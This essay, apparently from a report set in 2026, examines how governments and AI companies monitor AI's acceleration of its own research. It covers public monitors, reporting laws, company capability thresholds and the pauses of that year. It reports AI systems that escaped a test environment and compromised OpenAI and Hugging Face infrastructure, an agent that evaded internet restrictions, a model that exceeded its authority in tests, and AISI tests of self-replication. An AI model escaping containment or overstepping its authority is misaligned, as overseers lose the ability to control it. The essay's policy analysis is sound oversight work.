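If human-level AI could arrive within a few years, annual reports are too slow. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, therefore propose a system closer to quantitative finance, in which analysts combine many imperfect signals and update them constantly. They would feed computing budgets, benchmark results, hiring plans and companies' internal data into several statistical models, and people would adjust the output using what they know of the context. The indicators fall into five groups, each tied to a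 question on which forecasters disagree:

| Area | What to watch | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Scores on tests that resist memorisation | Whether current methods can reach genuine reasoning |
| AI research automation | Share of research tasks automated, and AI's part in new research directions | Whether AI could greatly shorten the time to further advances |
| Economic value | Use of AI beyond pilot projects, and national productivity | How far economic change lags behind capability |
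| Computing investment | Cost of training runs, and whether larger runs still bring gains | Whether current methods face diminishing returns |
| Security-sensitive abilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Whether AI can carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them |

Such measurements go out of date quickly. RAND's table puts leading models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, but another chapter of the same report lists a score of about 85% for a Google model in February 2026.

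The second row matters most for a singularity, and it depends on data that outsiders can't collect. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies record how many experiments AI agents run, how long the experiments last, how often they fail, and what kinds of problem staff delegate to the agents. The data could stay private for now, but companies should use a standard format so they could share it securely if governments later agreed to coordinate. This seems worth the small effort, since companies that begin with incompatible records would find it hard to reconstruct comparable histories later.

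No company has much reason to go first, because doing so might alarm regulators or help its rivals, while everyone would share the benefit. Sarma and colleagues think that voluntary industry commitments or government-arranged agreements may be necessary.

They are wary of treating the indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically. They see the system mainly as a way to keep officials informed and give them a common vocabulary. But an early warning helps only if someone has the authority and time to respond, so a monitoring system still needs a named recipient.

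### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK comes closest to having a public body that monitors AI progress. Its government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. AISI studied more than 30 leading systems in about its first two years.

AISI gets much of its access through voluntary agreements. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the department that oversees AISI, promises the institute priority technical access to the company's leading models. The two sides will also exchange information on "indicators of accelerating AI progress," economic effects and new security risks. Anyone monitoring whether AI is speeding up its own development would want those indicators, but the memorandum doesn't list them or say how often the company will report them. The agreement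 runs for 36 months. It is not legally binding, so Google DeepMind could share very little without breaking any law.

The same document covers help with public services, a possible version of Google's Gemini for government departments, and early access to scientific tools for British researchers. It states that taking part will not affect Google's chances of winning public contracts. Still, a government that wants a company's help in schools and laboratories may hesitate to publish findings the company dislikes.

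**What it measures repeatedly.** AISI's best-known series tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to CyberScoop, it uses an 80% success rate, stricter than METR's usual 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the successive readings:

| When AISI made the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
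|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| May 2026 | Two new models well above both trends | No new rate |

The February estimate covers progress since late 2024. If the November estimate also covered slower earlier years, part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of period, as it did with METR's doubling times.

The two models that beat the trends were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend. As with Anthropic's benchmark scores, it would take several more models to tell a lasting change from a single jump.

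AISI also runs longer tests on "cyber ranges," simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models reliably, but they are enough to show that a model can now complete the industrial control system attack, which every earlier model had failed.

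AISI also repeatedly estimates how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026, it found that one open-weight model matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short cyber tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on cyber ranges. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. These estimates overlap, so it is uncertain whether the gap has narrowed. The gap suggests how long defenders have to prepare before an ability that companies can restrict becomes available to everyone.

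AISI's science tests are useful for judging human equivalence because human experts have answered the same questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. AISI reports that leading models have far surpassed the experts in biology and are quickly catching up in chemistry. It warns that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as helpful in the laboratory as a trained researcher, so it also tests whether models can write experimental protocols and find out why an experiment failed.

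AISI has also tested models on simplified versions of the tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves onto other computers, such as obtaining computing power. Success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though the institute thought models were still unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions. These tests are more relevant to whether people could lose control of AI than to how fast it is improving.

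AISI acknowledges that its cyber results do not show how the rate of progress will change, when AI will reach a particular threshold or how models would perform against well-defended companies. The results also do not measure how well models do AI research. A model could become much better at finding security flaws without having better ideas for improving training methods, even though both tasks involve programming.

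The public also learns of changes after a delay. AISI estimated the 4.7-month doubling time in February and published it in May. At that rate, the task length would have grown by more than half in those three months. Ministers could have seen the figure earlier, which is one advantage of a monitor inside government.

### Other public monitors

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Commerce Department gave it that name in June 2025 and asked it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, test for national-security risks and assess foreign systems. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. *The Closing Window* recommends tracking other countries, and such comparisons do part of this, but they cover only models that Chinese companies have released.

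The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, require access to the models and run its own evaluations. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Office has no public series like AISI's, so for now it is mainly useful for finding out about particular companies.

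In the International AI Safety Report, an international panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews the available evidence for governments and the public. The panel can correct a misleading claim by comparing it with other research, but it has no investigative powers, so it can't uncover an acceleration in AI progress that companies have kept private.

| Monitor | What it may see | What it produces | Who receives it |
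|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Public data | Yearly statistics | The public |
| UK AISI | Models that companies agree to share | Repeated tests, especially of cyber skills | The British government and, in part, the public |
| US CAISI | Public models, and others by agreement | Evaluations of particular models | The American government and, in part, the public |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models it can demand by law | Checks on whether companies obey the law | The European Commission |
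| International AI Safety Report | Mainly published research | Reviews of the evidence | Governments and the public |

No body in the table combines AISI's repeated testing with the EU's power to demand access, and none publishes a regular measure of how far companies have automated AI research. AISI seems best placed to produce one, because its agreement with Google DeepMind already mentions acceleration. The EU AI Office could probably obtain better data if its powers clearly extended to internal research.

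These institutions have begun to share what they learn. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and share research and model access. In May 2026, Britain and Australia agreed to exchange information on new AI capabilities and how best to test for them, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its own institute at the time.

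AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview made other governments more interested in working with AISI. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) names France, Germany and Canada as possible partners, and says Britain planned to use a July meeting of the institutes to publish advice on evaluating models. Shared methods would make it easier to combine results from different countries, and smaller countries could avoid paying to repeat the same tests. But a company that gives one government confidential access may object if that government passes the results to others.

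### What the laws require about internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main duties on developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of [their] frontier models." Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite this clause as one reason to expect companies to report some details about automated research.

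SB 53 also requires these developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any such risk assessments, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

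The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply, and it lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider as possible sources of risk. Signatories also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. However, the Act mainly concerns models on the European market. Its introductory text says that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. It is debatable whether a model that helps design the company's next product falls under that exception.

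Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which indicators the company must report. Suppose a developer keeps its best model private and uses it to run most experiments, which doubles the pace of its research. In California it would have to explain how it manages the risks of internal use and send a summary of any assessment it made, but it could do both without disclosing the share of research done by AI or the change in pace. It would also have no incident to report if nothing went badly wrong. In Europe the company might argue that the EU AI Act didn't cover its private model until the model went on sale.

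SB 53 is still an advance because it regularly gives a public office information about how companies use their AI models internally. But the law only requires companies to describe a risk, and a regulator needs a number it can compare from quarter to quarter to tell whether AI progress is accelerating.

### Standard indicators and confidential totals

Chan and colleagues propose filling the gap by having companies report the same indicators to governments and outside auditors. These would include the figures on spending, algorithms and AI's share of the research that are missing from estimates of *r*. Companies would also explain how they supervise AI in important research decisions and how they decide to give it a larger role.

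Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider four of their fourteen metrics good candidates for confidential reports to governments: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, AI's attempts to undermine research, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. They rate the metrics for high-stakes decisions and the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive because these could reveal a company's strategy and how productively it uses its chips.

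Publishing only industry totals would protect some of these secrets, but it could also hide a large change at one company. If five companies of equal size each spend 10% of their research computing on AI agents and one raises its share to 60%, the industry-wide share rises to only 20%, the same as if all five had doubled theirs. A government would therefore need to see each company's data even if it published only the total. Totals also offer little secrecy when few companies report, since with only two, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own.

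Checking the reports is a larger problem, because a company that feared intervention could understate how much research it had automated. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that independent organisations collect some of the data, for example by surveying researchers with a standard set of questions. Companies would also have to use the same definitions. Otherwise one might count a task as automated whenever AI wrote the code, and another only if nobody checked the code.

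Even accurate figures could understate a coming speedup in research. If AI does 90% of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research can be at most ten times as fast. If AI then does half of the remaining work too, the limit doubles to twenty times, though the reported share rises only from 90% to 95%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could speed up progress dramatically while barely moving the metrics. Regulators would therefore need to know which tasks people still do, as well as how many.

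### Evaluators inside companies

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to work inside some AI companies, or to test models before company staff start using them. They cite two American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency bases examiners at the largest national banks.

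An evaluator based permanently at an AI company can notice changes that a visiting evaluator such as METR would miss. It could apply the same measurements to each new model and see how the company used the model from the first day.

The nuclear comparison also shows why legal authority matters. A plant's owner can't turn inspectors away because it dislikes their questions, whereas Anthropic could refuse METR's requests for data and decide what it published. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These pledges could bring better access much sooner than a law, but the companies would still choose their own inspectors unless a regulator appointed them and set their powers.

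Inspectors who are on site may still fail to act. The bank regulator had examiners at Wells Fargo while staff were opening large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. Its own review in 2017 found that it had missed early opportunities to deal with the problem. AI evaluators could face similar pressures if they depended on the company's goodwill or hoped to work there later. Moving them regularly between companies would help, but they would then learn several rivals' secrets.

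Secrecy is probably the strongest objection. An evaluator who understands why a company is speeding up may know exactly what its competitors want to learn, and every extra person with access is another target for spies. Companies could limit the danger by letting evaluators work only on secure computers and take away only agreed results. But with too many restrictions, evaluators couldn't check the companies' claims.

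Regulation can also harm competition. Sarma and colleagues warn that the expense of complying can favour large companies over startups. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest rules to companies with the most capable research systems, which would spare most small firms but require a reliable way to identify those companies. They also recognise that a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except one it favoured. Publishing the criteria for inspections and letting companies appeal to a court would make such abuse harder.

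These burdens seem justified for the few leading companies, because nobody else can supply the evidence. They are harder to justify for companies well behind, whose models outsiders can often test directly.

### The White House accord and the US–China channel

In September 2026 the American government chose a voluntary approach. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed an agreement on 29 September. The agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is not legally enforceable. In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force."

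An external auditor could make companies' figures more trustworthy, but only if it examined research automation and reported the results to someone outside the company, since the public would learn nothing from a report that went only to the board.

Chan and colleagues also want countries to share information about AI incidents and agree on when to report early-warning indicators, because a government that suspected a rival of a sudden advance might take dangerous steps to stop it. The United States and China took a first step on 25 September, when the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) describes the arrangement.

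The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. A steady acceleration in research would not count as an incident, so the two governments would have to raise it in the dialogue. Each would first need reliable figures from its own companies.

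## From measurement to decision: capability thresholds and pauses

A measurement is more likely to change what a company does if someone has decided in advance how to respond to it. AI companies use capability thresholds for this purpose. A complete threshold specifies a quantity to measure, a level that counts as serious, and the action to take at that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for AI research automation.

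### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version took effect in July 2026. Zinner describes two ways to meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and progress must seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

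The table compares this with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025).

| Threshold | Level | Main promised action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement of staff | A model could do the work of all its researchers and engineers | Monitor AI development closely, strengthen security, test alignment |
| Anthropic, pace of progress | Two years of progress in one, with automation a substantial cause | The same |
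| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet a stated security standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Protect the model against theft |
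| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Protect the model more strongly |

Google DeepMind also says it will review the safety case for large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced research thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level is the only one in the table that comes with a promise to halt development.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

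### Why the quantities matter

A threshold for researchers' productivity is much easier to reach than one for the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, explains why with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In the model, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of software progress depends on the square root of each. With computing power fixed, doubling that rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

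The same formula implies that doubling labour makes software progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Giving every researcher a full-time assistant would double the size of the team. OpenAI's High level is therefore probably well below the twofold acceleration in Anthropic's policy, while its Critical level, at five times the 2024 pace, is far above it.

OpenAI may already be close to High by this measure. Losing one assistant per researcher would halve a team's labour, and OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep their coding agents. But the 40% figure is an opinion about AI's current value to a team, and OpenAI bases its ratings on tests as well as judgement.

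In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in AI self-improvement. That rating predates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's current best models. OpenAI reportedly rated an Astra model High in November, but this is unconfirmed.

### A threshold that changed a release

The clearest case of a measurement changing a company's conduct comes from cyber security. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out the conditions under which its framework rates a model Critical. The model must be able either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

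In August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* says the company had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI restricted internal work on the model and later confirmed it as its first at the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026).

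OpenAI still released Astra in September, but the public version refuses some advanced cyber tasks. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, gives the example of writing working code to exploit a software flaw. Approved security specialists would gradually get access with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule out the dangerous ability, which put the burden of proof on the claim that Astra was safe enough. This approach suits a warning system because tests can easily miss what a model could do with better instructions or more time. It also depends on there being a specific ability that the company can restrict. A company can stop customers from using a model to write attacks, but faster AI research happens inside the company, so limits on a public product do not slow it.

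### Anthropic's first determination

Anthropic assesses its models against its policy in published risk reports. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the staff survey was weak.

METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI might substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. A company could show that no model can replace its researchers and still have a serious problem, because people working with AI might already be making progress much faster.

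METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It relied partly on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and partly on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The absence of reports was reasonable evidence once the model had been in use for some time, but it could not have given an early warning. METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would reveal changes sooner.

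Anthropic responded with proposed corrections, which METR also reviewed. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

### The second determination, and a threshold at 1.97

Anthropic changed its AI research threshold before its next report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), which lists the new threshold among the changes to its policy. The report again rated the risk from automated research as low, but a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes this rating as held with less conviction than before because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

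According to Zinner, the August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started the acceleration in 2025, but believed AI had become a key factor in sustaining it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's later estimate from benchmark scores, for example, had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a company's models now gain 19 points a year on an index, up from an average of 10 in earlier years. Progress is then 1.9 times as fast. Compared with the fastest sustained period before AI helped much, when the models gained 12 points a year, it is only 1.6 times as fast. Under its policy, Anthropic considers both the fastest such period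 and the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, which it has to estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered up to 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

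The published estimates then kept rising. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in September and that METR estimated 1.9 times in November. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, though she had not seen the redacted evidence.

Anthropic changed its position within days. On 2 November, it said in a filing for its share sale that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it.

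The last two statements can both be true. The first concerned one model, whereas the second reflected Anthropic's overall progress and its expectations for future models. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. If Anthropic waited for benchmark results, it would act only after the faster research had already produced new models.

A forecast gives an earlier warning but is harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Outsiders would therefore not be able to tell if it declared the threshold met too early or too late.

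### Who decides, and on whose data?

Anthropic wrote the threshold, collected most of the data, chose the baseline and decided when it had met the condition. METR could challenge the company's reasoning but not overrule it, and Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence the public saw.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report for METR, under different terms. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto could still matter when a finding is more damaging.

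In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis of its acceleration and of where it stands relative to the policy. The report would help if it included the forecasts behind the determination, or at least enough detail to compare them with later results.

The promised response also leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. Zinner lists its main plans:

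- record critical AI development work, and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
- carry out ambitious security research
- assess models' alignment by examining their internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour
- test its safeguards so thoroughly that it finds more ways around them than all the outside participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.

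Rodriguez explains that Anthropic planned to have serious security and monitoring measures in place by the time it reached the threshold. On 10 November, however, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having reached the threshold. Outsiders could not tell how much of the protection its policy calls for at that level was ready.

### How much margin does a threshold need?

A threshold has to allow for the time between a change in capability and an effective response. Suppose it takes three months to detect that AI has reached the threshold, two months to decide what to do, and four months to put safeguards in place. If the measured capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, during those nine months.

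Suppose a company needs the safeguards before its models reach a 40-hour time horizon. The warning would have to come at a horizon of 40/4.8, or about 8.4 hours. The table shows how this warning point changes with the speed of progress and when the company builds the safeguards in advance, so it needs only five months to respond.

| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Warning level with a nine-month response | Warning level with a five-month response |
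|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 times | 16.4 hours | 24.4 hours |
| 4 months | 4.8 times | 8.4 hours | 16.8 hours |
| 2 months | 22.6 times | 1.8 hours | 7.1 hours |

If AI begins to accelerate its own development, a warning threshold that once left enough time to prepare safeguards may no longer do so. Halving the doubling time from four months to two raises growth over nine months from about 5-fold to about 23-fold. A company that expects acceleration therefore has to set its threshold lower than the current trend suggests, or prepare its safeguards before the threshold is reached.

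Preparing in advance shortens the response and allows the company to set the threshold higher, which reduces false alarms. The disadvantage is the cost of building protection that the company may not need for years.

Acceleration thresholds also need a margin because a company may recognise an acceleration late. In its share filings, Anthropic originally warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. If a company recognises six months late that it has crossed a twofold threshold, the threshold in practice takes effect at whatever pace the company has reached by then.

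A company can also slow the process it is trying to measure. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a delay of 60 to 90 days. But he said even a limited delay would keep a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

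A 14-day wait would set a minimum generation time, which would rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense. It would have more effect as generations got shorter, adding about 8% to a six-month generation and a third to a six-week one. But it would still allow extremely fast progress, with up to 26 generations a year. A 90-day wait would allow about four.

### False alarms and missed warnings

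A lower threshold gives more time to respond but produces more false alarms. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much disruption the response would cause compared with the harm it could prevent.

Suppose a six-week delay causes a loss of one unit, and a missed warning would cause a loss of 20 units. If the delay would prevent the larger loss, it is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of being real. A year-long halt would cause a loss of about 8.7 units at the same rate, so the warning would need at least a 43% chance of being real.

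In the earlier example based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 23% of alarms were real. Such an alarm would justify a six-week delay but not a year-long halt. Even if the short delay prevented only half of the harm, it would be worthwhile if 10% of alarms were real. The harm from losing control of AI could be much greater than 20 units, and some people think it is close to zero, so these figures aren't enough to decide policy. But they support using a series of thresholds, with responses that become more disruptive as the evidence gets stronger.

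Anthropic's policy already separates some measures in this way, but competition gives a company more to lose from every response. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that stops alone may lose its lead even if it was right to stop. This risk is the best argument for Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unconditional pledge, and also a reason to doubt that any company will keep such a pledge when doing so would hurt its business.

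A rule for the whole industry would reduce the disadvantage of pausing, because no company would gain from ignoring a warning. But a false alarm would then delay useful products across the industry, and foreign companies might not comply. Repeated false alarms would also make people less willing to respond to a real warning.

### Is there a fire alarm?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, argued that no event would make people generally agree that it was time to act. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those in a room with two actors who ignored it.

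Yudkowsky's explanation was that people look to others to see whether a situation is an emergency, while trying to appear calm themselves. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are tests or mistakes, but it tells everyone at once that leaving is acceptable. He expected AI researchers to keep disagreeing about how close AGI was until very late, with nobody wanting to look foolish by reacting first.

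The delays and pauses of 2026 offer a partial test. Two of OpenAI's came in late September. Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters reported that it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

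| When | What the company held back | Immediate reason | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some internal work on Astra | Results of cyber tests | Indicator |
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Models had broken into Hugging Face | Incident |
| September | OpenAI: training and tool use for its best models | An agent had evaded internet restrictions | Incident |
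| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Indicator |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher safety standard | Judgement |

The Hugging Face attack came closest to an alarm. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People could see that something had gone wrong without interpreting an index. The incident was evidence that AI systems could evade control, but it revealed little about how fast AI research was progressing.

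Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had given much faster progress since the summer as the first of two reasons for wanting to slow down. The delay also came shortly after METR's assessment and Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold. Indicators therefore seem likely to have influenced the decision, though Anthropic has not said that the threshold required the delay.

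Anthropic has used the time for some of the work its policy calls for. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So the work was useful, but the company had reached its threshold with many flaws still to fix.

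Yudkowsky was right that there would be no common signal. Anthropic made its determination in an amendment to a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Some people who read METR's findings shortened their forecasts dramatically, while others doubted the evidence.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker as a prediction that people would fail to act. Two leading companies slowed some of their work before human-level AI had clearly arrived, and at least some of those decisions followed test results. Yudkowsky could reply that these were short, partial pauses by companies that continued to compete. If capability doubles every four months, a six-week pause gives up only about 27% growth, and six weeks is much shorter than the nine months the response took in the timing example.

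In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that what Anthropic treats as best practice is still badly inadequate, and that its race to build better models encourages others to race too. If he is right, a company could follow its own policy carefully and still fail to make development safe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes giving government part of the decision. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and a regulator could block either step. Companies would no longer have the final say over their own thresholds. The regulator would have to decide how much acceleration is too much, and do so in time for the decision to have an effect.
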